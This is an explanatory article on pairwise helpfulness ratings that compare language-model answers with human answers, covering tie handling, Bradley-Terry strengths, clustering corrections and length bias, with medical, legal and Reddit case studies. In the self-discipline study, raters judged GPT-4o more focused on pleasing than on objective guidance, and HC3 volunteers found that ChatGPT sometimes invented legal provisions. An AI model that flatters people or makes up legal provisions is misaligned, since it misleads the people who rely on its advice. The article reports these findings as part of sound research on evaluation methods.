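# Pairwise helpfulness ratings of language-model answers against human answers, and their biases

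## How a pairwise rating works and what a win rate measures

In a pairwise helpfulness rating, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the more helpful one. To compare language models with people, researchers pair a model's answer with one from a person, called the human responder. The rater may be a member of the public, an expert or a second language model, called a model judge. A source's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters chose its answer.

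Models often win pairwise comparisons against people. Nyarko, Salinas and Fri report in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* that when sixteen American law professors compared models' answers with those of their peers, the models' average win rate was 75.33%. People use such figures as evidence that models answer better than humans do. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the human baseline, meaning the whole set of human answers and the conditions under which people wrote them. It also depends on how researchers collect and count raters' choices, and on what raters respond to, since length, detail, tone and a guess about authorship can all affect their choices.

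### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks: "My landlord has kept my deposit for two months. What can I do?" Researchers collect one answer from a housing adviser and one from a model. They remove names and other signs of the source, then show the answers side by side under the question, labeled "A" and "B", in random order. A rater reads both and clicks on the more helpful one. The click counts as a win for one source and a loss for the other. If raters make 1,000 choices and pick the model 750 times, the model's win rate is 75% and the human responders' is 25%.

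Blinding means hiding from raters who or what wrote each answer. Without it, a rater's choice would reflect their opinion of chatbots or experts as well as their opinion of the answer. Text is hard to blind fully because style can reveal the writer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare models' work products with those of experienced people in the same occupation. They removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, and warned that graders may still have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Researchers can at least test for this. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compared therapists' answers with models', asked participants whether they thought a model had written the answer, then tested whether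 those who could tell the difference gave different ratings.

Showing the two answers in random order guards against a rater's tendency to favour one position. This tendency seems mild in human raters. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of comparisons for training models, favoured the second answer by 5.1%, though this may be partly because stronger models supplied more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, repeated a tenth of its pairs with the order flipped, and raters kept their verdict more than 90% of the time. The 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also show only a slight position bias.

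Randomising the order of the answers keeps position from favouring either source, but position can still affect the win rate. Choices that raters make by position split evenly between the two sources on average, which moves the win rate towards 50%. If a tenth of choices are made by position and the model wins 80% of the rest, the measured win rate is 77%.

### Ties

Many studies use forced choice, which doesn't allow ties. This keeps the tally simple but records indifference as a preference. Other studies let raters decline to choose, and the win rate then depends on how the study handles ties.

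The video-editing test *Timeline-Bench* (2026) includes a tie option. Forty-three professional editors watched an AI agent's edit and a human reference edit of the same footage, in random order and without knowing which was which. They then chose the version they would use for the project or said they had no meaningful preference. The published figure is a win-or-tie rate. Patwardhan and colleagues also used a win-or-tie rate as their headline figure in 2025. Graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model in their test at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or level with the human expert's. Because this figure includes ties, reading it as a win rate overstates how often the model won.

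Researchers can also subtract losses from wins. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which compares medical AI tools with one another, uses this "win difference". A forced-choice win rate of 75% corresponds to a win difference of 50 points, so the same result can look quite different in two papers. Researchers can instead drop ties and count only decisive choices. Lee (2026) did so deliberately as a best case in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, and found that ties cluster in closely matched pairs. Counting them shrinks the apparent gap between two sources.

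### What the format leaves out

Researchers could instead show raters one answer at a time and ask for a score from 1 to 5, but coarse scores hide differences that people can see. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had received the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. With a model judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. An advantage of separate scores is that two poor answers can both get a 1, whereas a forced choice still makes the less bad one the winner.

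Marking answers against a key suits questions with a settled answer, such as a sum or a multiple-choice item. The result is the percentage of questions the model got right, which does not depend on comparison with another answer. The tenant's question has no key because several answers could be good, and questions like this are the main reason for using comparisons. But a rater may prefer an answer that contains a confident error about the law, which marking against a key would catch.

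Pairwise ratings can also rank models against each other. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known case, a website where visitors vote between the replies of two models. These votes don't show whether any of the models beats a person, because none of the replies are written by people. When a model is compared with people, its win rate depends on who they are and how much time they had. A model that wins 75% of comparisons against hurried volunteers might win 40% against specialists who had an afternoon to write their answers.

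### Odds and the Bradley-Terry model

A win rate of 75% means three wins for every loss, or odds of 3 to 1. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, which is ln 3 = 1.10 in this case, because log-odds add up in a way that percentages do not. The Elo scale used in chess expresses the same quantity as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 equal a difference of about 191 points.

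| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |

The log-odds are also the difference between two strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per source. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to work on chess by Zermelo in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If source A has strength *a* and source B has strength *b*, both positive numbers, then

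P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

or, in the other form,

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln a − ln b.

With strengths of 3 and 1, the formula gives 75%. When a study has only two sources, the model and all human responders grouped together, the formula only restates the win rate on a different scale.

When more than two sources are compared, the Bradley-Terry formula can rank them differently from raw win rates because it accounts for the strength of each source's opponents. In an invented example, model A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with novices, model B wins 50 of 100 with experts, and the experts win 80 of 100 with novices. The raw win rates are 75% for A, 65% for the experts over their two match-ups, and 50% for B. If the novices' strength is set at 1, A's strength is 3, because it beat them three to one. The experts' strength is 4, because they beat the novices four to one, and B's is also 4, because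 it drew level with the experts. The formula therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B would beat A in 4 of 7 comparisons, about 57%.

In larger data sets the strengths rarely fit every pairing exactly, so software searches for the values at which each source's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A tie can count as half a win, as in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025). When every source meets every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by raw win rate, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. The rankings can differ when some pairs meet more often than others, which is common.

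No rater in the example compared A with B, so the correction rests on an assumption. The 57% follows only if odds multiply along a chain, so that B's record against experts and the experts' record against novices together determine how B would do against novices. This assumption can fail. For example, raters might like B for its warmth when the rival is a dry expert but find the same warmth irrelevant next to a chatty novice. Researchers can add terms to the formula for features such as length and formatting, which is the idea behind style control, but the correction still needs the assumption.

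### How often, not by how much

A win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning answer was. An account of comparison from the psychologist Thurstone, which Hamilton and colleagues use as one route to the Bradley-Terry model, helps explain why. In his account, each rater perceives the quality of each answer with some error and picks whichever seems better. The win rate therefore reflects the true difference relative to the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.01, nearly every rater picks an answer that is better by 0.1 on some scale of usefulness. If the typical error is 10, only about 76% pick an answer that is better by 10, even though its advantage is a hundred times larger.

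If two answers are identical except for a glaring typo in one, and raters must choose between them, the clean answer wins 100% of the time because every rater sees the typo and has no other reason to choose. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares this case with a pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose almost unanimously there too, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. The problem is worse at exactly 100%, where the odds have no upper bound and the fitted strength goes to infinity in both cases.

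Win rates averaged across questions have the same problem. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model fixes a critical medical error on one question, an improvement worth 100 units to the user, while a rival has slightly better wording on two other questions, worth 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no method that uses only which answer won can reliably identify the model people would want most overall.

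Some wins are much stronger than others, but a plain tally gives them all the same weight. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) examined comparisons of text summaries in which raters had also marked their confidence on a nine-point slider. Raters judged the winner only "possibly" better in 26% of pairs and "definitely" better in 30%. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to swap the worse answer in a pair for the better, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. A swap from a spreadsheet error message to a proper list of data structures received a value of 6.34 on their scale, while a swap from a chatty but accurate definition of "nuclear family" to a more formal one received 0.13. The extra question lengthened the task by 6 to 10%. The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are imprecise, but that probably doesn't fully explain a fiftyfold difference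 between two ordinary wins.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another is not always worthwhile. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary choices can recover the correct order of a set of items better than graded ones, even though they carry less information about each pair. Binary choices may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to know which source ranks first. But a win rate, however high, is not enough to support the claim that a model's answers are *much* better than people's.

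### Why 3,000 comparisons can be worth 640

A win rate can be imprecise even when it is based on many comparisons, because the comparisons often share a small set of questions, and choices about the same question are not independent. If the human answer to one question is poor, most raters who see that question will pick the model's answer, and the seventieth such choice adds little information beyond the first ten.

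The usual correction is the design effect, a formula from survey sampling by Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies to evaluations of this kind:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of comparisons per question, and ρ is the correlation between two choices on the same question. Suppose a study similar to the law professors' has 3,000 comparisons over 40 questions, or 75 per question, and a win rate of 75%. If ρ is 0.05, a correlation too weak for most people to notice in the data, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 74 = 4.7. The effective number of comparisons is then 3,000 / 4.7, or about 640, and the 95% interval around the win rate widens from about ±1.5 percentage points to about ±3.4.

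Hiring more raters for the same questions barely narrows the interval. With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of comparisons can never exceed 40 / 0.05 = 800, so even a million comparisons would leave an interval of about 3 points either side. Three thousand comparisons on 3,000 different questions would reduce that to 1.5 points. The budget is therefore better spent on more questions first and on repeat ratings second.

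The adjustment can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic's models on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. The standard error that accounts for this grouping was 3.05 times the naive one on one test, but only 1.10 times on another. The size of the adjustment depends on how similar the answers within a group are, which has to be measured from the data. For repeated answers to the same question, Miller recommends averaging them and treating each question's average as a single observation. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead accounts for grouping by repeatedly resampling whole groups at random rather than single observations.

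Even these methods are less reliable with only 40 questions. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, because with fewer the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including clustered ones, can fail in small samples. Despite these problems, 40 questions are enough to distinguish a 75% win rate from 50%, but usually not a 53% one.

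Lee gives a rule of thumb for how many decisive, independent choices a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a preference: 2.63 divided by the square of the true win rate's distance from one half. That is about 42 choices for a true win rate of 75% and 731 for 56%. With 75 choices per question and the correlation above, the 731 would rise to roughly 3,400. When a small study finds no significant difference between a model and people, the most likely explanation is often that the study was too small, so it would be a mistake to report that the two are equally good.

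### Pairs or posts: fact-checking notes on X

Clustering affects the width of the interval, but weighting can change the win rate itself. In a field study on X, formerly Twitter, weighting moved the win rate across 50%. X lets users attach short, sourced corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful each note is. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a note writer built on language models on X from November 2025 through January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

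In Li and Bakker's study, raters marked each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, rather than choosing between two notes. X's algorithm combined the marks of many users into a helpfulness score that favors notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Li and Bakker then paired each model note with each human note on the same post, which gave 1,020 pairs from 606 posts, and counted the higher-scoring note in each pair as the winner. The model's win rate was 52.3% (95% interval 49.2 to 55.3) when every pair counted equally, and 46.4% (interval 42.8 to 50.1) when every post counted equally.

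The two figures can differ because some posts attracted several human notes and so supplied several pairs. Suppose the model's note outscores all six human notes on one post and loses to the only human note on each of three others. The model has then won 6 of 9 pairs but only 1 of 4 posts. In the real data, the model's win rate is also higher by pairs than by posts, which means that it did better on posts with more pairs. Both counts are valid, but the pair count estimates how often the model's note outscores a human note drawn at random, while the post count estimates how often it does so on a *post* drawn at random. The post count seems closer to what most readers want to know, and *Timeline-Bench* likewise averages within each task before averaging over tasks. Neither count establishes a winner, though, because both of Li and Bakker's intervals include 50%.

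The scores were also biased against the model. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so the model's notes tended to arrive late. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's algorithm pulls scores with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recomputed the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Raters could also see which notes were AI-written, because X labels them, and the label may have pushed ratings in either direction.

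A further analysis comes nearer to an ordinary pairwise rating. In 21,978 cases the same person had rated both a model note and a human note on one post. On a three-step scale most of these were bound to be ties, and 71.0% were. The model's note got the better mark in 15.8% of cases and the human note in 13.2%. Any of the following could appear as the model's result:

| Treatment of ties | Model notes | Human notes |
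|---|---|---|
| Wins only, ties in the total | 15.8% | 13.2% |
| Ties dropped | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Ties as half a win | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| Wins and ties together | 86.8% | 84.2% |

Li and Bakker report the 54.4% figure. It would be equally accurate to report that the model's notes were rated level with or above the human notes in 87% of cases, or that the human notes were rated level with or above the model's in 84%.

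## What raters are asked and what they count as helpful

"Helpful" can mean several things, and studies that report a win rate for helpfulness don't all ask raters the same question. A tenant with a missing deposit might find a short, reassuring reply more helpful tonight and a draft letter to the landlord more helpful next week. A housing adviser comparing the same two replies might judge them by whether she would be willing to send them under her own name.

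### Helpful to whom, and for what

The person who asked the question is the most direct judge of the answers. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two replies to their question and lets them pick one, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines these choices as a source of training data. These users know what they wanted, but they have little reason to read both replies carefully because they aren't rewarded for consistent choices.

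Studies that compare models with people usually rely on outside raters, who have to imagine a reader. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, told raters to pretend the question was their own. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters read a description of a person and judged which of two answers to a coding request served that person better. Their instructions said that correctness was not the criterion, so a rater could follow them and still prefer an answer with a bug. The professional editors in *Timeline-Bench* chose the video they would use for the project, which is closer to the adviser's question of what to send.

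Researchers can also leave "helpful" undefined. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that, in its own data collection, it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful. This keeps the researchers' views out of the ratings, but two raters may then disagree because they are answering different questions, and a single win rate doesn't show this.

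Even the same rater may answer the same question differently a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two replies they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their first choices. They favored the same reply again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The group was small, and switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, but many slight preferences seem weak enough to disappear within days.

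### ChatGPT against human answers in 2023

Guo and colleagues ran an early test of this kind soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They built the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3), with 24,322 questions in English and 12,853 in Chinese.

All the human answers came from existing text, mostly question-and-answer collections where experts or highly voted web users had replied. For questions about technical concepts, Guo and colleagues used text from Wikipedia and the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike as the expert's answer. They entered each question into ChatGPT's website in a new conversation. For questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, they added that phrase to the prompt so that ChatGPT would write for the same audience.

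Eight volunteers rated helpfulness. Guo and colleagues call them experts because they used ChatGPT frequently, but they were not chosen for knowledge of medicine or law. Each volunteer saw a question with one human answer and one from ChatGPT, imagined having asked the question, and picked the answer more helpful to them. Guo and colleagues sampled about 30 questions from each domain and averaged the choices of two to five raters. The table gives the share of choices that went to ChatGPT and the average length, in words, of the answers in the whole collection.

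| Questions | ChatGPT more helpful | Human length | ChatGPT length |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English, all** | 57% | 143 | 198 |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 59% | 134 | 195 |
| General knowledge | 72% | 35 | 132 |
| Computer science concepts | 71% | 229 | 208 |
| Medicine | 23% | 93 | 210 |
| Finance | 60% | 202 | 226 |
| **Chinese, all** | 54% | 102 | 115 |
| General questions | 50% | 94 | 151 |
| Encyclopedia concepts | 60% | 112 | 77 |
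| Factual questions | 63% | 24 | 78 |
| Medicine | 30% | 92 | 165 |
| Finance | 75% | 81 | 121 |
| Psychology | 67% | 255 | 165 |
| Law | 56% | 29 | 144 |

With only 30 questions in a domain, any share between roughly 32% and 68% is compatible with an even split, and seven of the twelve domains fall in that range. Both medical results are below it, so ChatGPT's loss there is probably real, at least for these raters and these answers. Its wins on English general knowledge, computer science concepts and Chinese finance also look real.

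Guo and colleagues singled out finance and psychology as areas where ChatGPT did well, and wrote that it usually gave more concrete and specific suggestions there. In medicine, they thought its answers were often lengthy, while human experts got straight to the point. They arrived at both explanations by reading the answers afterwards. They did not vary concreteness or length while keeping the rest of an answer the same, so they could not tell whether either one changed raters' choices.

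The rest of their data gives some reason to doubt that length put people off. ChatGPT's English medical answers were 2.3 times as long as the human ones, but its general-knowledge answers were 3.8 times as long and won 72% of the time. It also did well in all three domains where its answers were shorter than the human ones. Length may still have put people off in medicine, where a worried reader wants to know what to do, but it doesn't explain the results across domains.

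The explanation based on specificity seems to conflict with comments from volunteers who browsed the collection after the ratings and described how the two kinds of answer differed. Summarizing these comments, Guo and colleagues wrote that *human* answers were more specific and cited sources in more detail, especially in medical, legal and technical advice. ChatGPT sometimes invented legal provisions. "Specific" may have meant a clear list of steps in the explanation and exact references in the comments, and a rater could respond differently to each.

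Raters may also have reacted to the source. In a separate task, the same group of volunteers correctly identified which of two answers ChatGPT had written in 90% of English cases and 93% of Chinese ones, so removing names did little to blind them. Frequent users might favor ChatGPT in general but distrust it about their health, which would produce a similar pattern. Many of the volunteers were also friends and family of the researchers. HC3 is best read as a record of how a few early users reacted to the first version of ChatGPT. Its domain figures are too imprecise, and the model too old, to support a claim about current models.

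### Best overall or best over months

A rater who imagines being the asker will probably judge advice by how it seems at the time of reading. Advice can also be judged by what happens later, and in *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked the same raters to judge it both ways.

The posts came from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with habits and self-discipline. The first of two studies used 50 posts, with four replies to each. Two replies were human comments from the thread, the highest-scoring one and one at the 90th percentile. These are a stronger human baseline than random comments because a large audience had already selected them. The other two replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were instructed to write like a typical Reddit commenter.

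The 161 raters worked as teachers, human resources staff, coaches, therapists or in similar jobs. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but acknowledge that the label may not strictly apply. Each rater read two posts and scored all four unlabeled replies to each, from 1 to 7, on six statements:

- The response is likely to be effective.
- It is clear and thorough.
- It is supportive and respectful.
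- It fits the person's own situation.
- It is more focused on pleasing the person than on objective guidance.
- The rater would seek advice from this commenter again.

Raters then ranked the four replies twice, without ties, first by overall effectiveness. For the second ranking, raters were asked to "imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months" and to rank the replies by long-term benefit, considering whether the advice was feasible and whether the person would stay motivated.

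Kumar and colleagues turned each ranking into pairwise results and scored each source by the share of the other three sources it outranked. For a model, one of those three is the other model, so its score isn't a win rate against people. If both models outranked both human comments every time, their average score would be only 83%, because one model must rank below the other.

Raters ranked both models clearly above both Reddit comments on overall effectiveness and scored them higher on the favorable statements. They also gave GPT-4o a higher score than the top Reddit comment on the statement about pleasing. So the same people who found GPT-4o's advice more effective also found it more eager to please, which a single question about helpfulness would not have shown.

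When raters thought about long-term benefit, the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew, and GPT-4o moved ahead of GPT-5. The two models had been about level on overall effectiveness. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the framing of the question changed the order of the models, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o's lead was not statistically significant (*t* = 1.78, corresponding to *p* ≈ 0.08). They also compared the two models within each question, but did not test whether the gap between them differed between questions. It is safer to conclude that models beat popular Reddit comments under both questions.

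A follow-up gives better evidence that the wording can matter. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had 159 people with advice-giving experience rank replies from four versions of a small open model, with no human replies included. Raters ranked the replies once by what the advice seeker would want now, and once by what would help them make progress even if it was less comforting. One version had learned to adjust how much it comforted or challenged the person depending on the situation. It outranked the original model 49.5% of the time on immediate preference, which is no improvement, and 56.3% of the time on longer-term help. This time the researchers tested the difference between the two results, which was 6.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0).

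The same raters expected more long-term benefit from that version's replies, but they also judged them slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale.

The wording of the question made almost no difference in an earlier experiment by Kumar, Vold and colleagues, where the replies differed more in quality. Versions of the model trained to imitate human advice outranked the original in only 23 to 25% of rankings for immediate preference and 25 to 26% for longer-term help. Raters also found these models' replies less truthful and more harmful. The choice of question probably matters most when two answers are close in overall quality but one is less comforting and more useful.

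In both of these projects, the "long-term" ratings are still predictions that strangers make a few minutes after reading. People may also see their own use of advice differently later. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat histories from 52 people and showed them how often they had asked a chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them. Participants had underestimated this, and many were unhappy about it and planned to do it less. They were not comparing answers, but their reaction suggests that people can welcome a reply that settles a question for them and think worse of it later.

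### What people say they value and what they reward

Researchers could try to avoid the vagueness of "helpful" by asking people which qualities they care about. This works only if people's stated priorities match their choices. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public collection of conversations from late 2023.

PRISM's participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI model's answers were to them. They then held conversations, usually six. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 replies from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people.

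Nearly everyone said that helpfulness and factuality mattered, with average importance scores of 89.6 and 88.7. Because these ratings differed little between people, Chen and colleagues looked at how much each person valued each quality relative to the others. They paired seven qualities with features that a computer can measure in a text, such as the number of numerals and capitalized words for "factual and informative". They then checked whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave higher scores to replies with more of the matching feature.

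On average, raters' priorities were hardly related to how they scored replies. When a person's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, a reply with one standard deviation more of the matching feature gained only an extra 0.09 points out of 100 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25).

People may appear not to know what they want partly because of how the qualities were measured. Counting numbers and capitalized words doesn't show whether a statement is true. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a second measure, based on how *other* participants had perceived each model. They checked, for example, whether people who prioritized creativity gave higher scores to models that other participants had found creative. With this measure, the average link between priorities and scores rose to 0.93 points. It fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.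 People's stated priorities therefore partly predict which models they will like.

The link is still small. Within a typical conversation, a participant's highest and lowest scores were 52 points apart. Chen and colleagues also built a statistical model that used only patterns shared across people to predict which of two replies a person would score higher. It was right for 65.8% of pairs, and adding the person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve its accuracy.

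Scores were tied at least as closely to features the survey never mentioned as to features meant to match its questions. Length had the strongest link. Lists and headings were associated with higher scores, and refusals or reminders that the writer was an AI with lower ones. Participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative. A rater who was responding to length could therefore sincerely say they chose the more factual answer.

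Asking raters for their reasons doesn't fully solve this. In PRISM, the reasons people gave for a choice closely matched how they perceived the chosen reply but had little relation to its measured features. More concrete comments were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. Researchers who want to know whether raters like brevity would do better to ask about brevity than about "clarity".

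Models wrote all of these replies, and participants scored them one at a time, so the results may not carry over exactly to pairs that include a human answer. But they give little reason to expect that asking "Which is more accurate?" instead of "Which is more helpful?" would stop raters from rewarding length.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Datasets of pairwise choices differ in their questions, raters and answers. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding what people reward in each dataset without requiring researchers to guess the relevant features in advance.

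Movva and colleagues turn each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes the difference using an average of four out of 32 possible features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the descriptions that hold up on new pairs and estimate how much each feature changes an answer's predicted win rate when the difference in length stays the same.

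They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Direct, relevant answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets, but many other preferences varied. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, but less likely in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices. In Community Alignment, which was built to include answers with diverse values, answers with actionable steps gained 17 points over those with abstract advice about mindset. On Reddit, answers that offered anecdotes and encouragement instead of actionable guidance gained 10 points.

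The datasets differ in too many ways for us to attribute these reversals to taste. Reddit users vote in public on replies to a stranger's post, while Arena visitors choose between two replies to their own prompt. Movva and colleagues measured associations, so they cannot say how much of a reversal comes from the people, the topics or the instructions.

Ratings can also only reveal preferences about things that differ between the answers. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about their values. In PRISM, the replies often differed in whether the model engaged with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, where one model had produced four deliberately varied replies, they differed more in the content of the advice. The same limit applies when raters compare a model's answer with a person's. If neither answer to the tenant mentions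 the deadline for making a claim, the ratings can't show whether raters would have cared about it.

Even a strong preference can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points. When Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left.

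These differences also matter when choosing a human baseline. Reddit users, who may like humor and personal stories, had voted the human comments in the self-discipline study to the top. The study's raters judged those comments on effectiveness and long-term benefit. If Movva and colleagues' Reddit results hold for that forum, which they may not, part of the models' advantage came from judging the human comments by a standard that Reddit users had not used to select them.

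## How answer length affects the choice

When a model's answer beats a person's, it is often the longer one. People in the PRISM data gave longer replies higher scores and perceived them as more factual, but this doesn't establish a bias, because a longer answer can be better. The overall preference for longer replies seems modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model told to prefer the longer reply would agree with 57.1% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with 50% for guessing. All the replies in those datasets came from models, though, and a model's answer and a person's can differ in length much more than two models' answers do.

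### Why a longer answer might win

Suppose one answer advises the tenant to write to the landlord, and a longer one adds the deadline for making a claim and what to do if the landlord doesn't reply. The longer answer is more helpful because it covers more of what the tenant might need. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that attributes model judges' preference for longer answers mainly to the extra information in them. Patients often want more information too. In a trial from late 2018, *A Chatbot Versus Physicians to Provide Information for Patients With Breast Cancer*, 142 patients read answers from either physicians or an early chatbot, and afterwards 62% wanted more information and 4% wanted less. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, some patients called hospital websites superficial and praised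 ChatGPT's more detailed explanations.

A long answer can also suggest that the writer made an effort. Someone who complains to a hospital wants attention as well as information, and a brief reply can look dismissive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, ChatGPT's replies to complaints averaged 238 words and those of hospital staff averaged 76. Between 87% and 97% of participants preferred ChatGPT's reply, depending on the scenario. But length is poor evidence of effort when a model wrote the answer. In a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, described below, GPT-4o took an average of 2.7 seconds per answer, while physicians took 87 seconds to write answers less than half as long.

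A longer answer can look thorough without being more reliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people how likely a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and others with only a statement of how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where guessing gives 50%. A rater with the same tendency would favor the longer of two equally reliable answers, though participants in this study weren't choosing between answers.

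A drawback of longer answers is that they take more time to read. Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, put 100 patients' questions to two chatbots in May 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers averaged 889 words and GPT-4o's averaged 477, while those from physicians on a paid telehealth website averaged 194. At 240 words a minute, Gemini's average answer takes almost four minutes to read and the physicians' takes less than one. The chatbots' answers were also harder to read, with Gemini's at an eleventh-grade level and the physicians' at a ninth-grade level.

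Pairwise ratings largely don't reflect the extra time it takes to read a longer answer. A careful rater has to read both answers before choosing, so picking the longer one takes no extra time, and a careless rater can skim. Clinicians who use models to draft their replies do have to spend that time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which access to drafts was associated with more time spent reading, no change in the time spent replying, and longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and didn't consistently save time.

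Coverage and reading time are part of helpfulness, because they affect what the asker can do and how long it takes them. Preferring a longer answer because it falsely seems more thorough is a bias. Apparent effort is harder to classify, since a worried person may be glad that someone took time over their question, but a rater who infers effort from a model's word count is making a mistake.

Word counts and verbosity ratings can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of useful detail. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* rated verbosity relative to the length the question called for, but their guide counted an answer as verbose whichever of the two made it long.

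### Physicians on Reddit against ChatGPT

An early medical comparison shows how hard it is to separate these effects. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check health professionals' credentials. A verified physician had answered each question in October 2022. That December, the researchers entered each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

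The researchers removed phrases that revealed the source and showed the two answers in random order. Three health professionals from a team of five judged each pair, choosing the better answer and rating both for quality and empathy on five-point scales. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations (95% interval 75.0 to 81.8). ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' answers.

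ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. A quarter of the physicians' answers had 17 words or fewer. The physicians' answers were probably short because of the setting, since the paid physicians in Burns and colleagues' sample wrote almost as much as ChatGPT did here.

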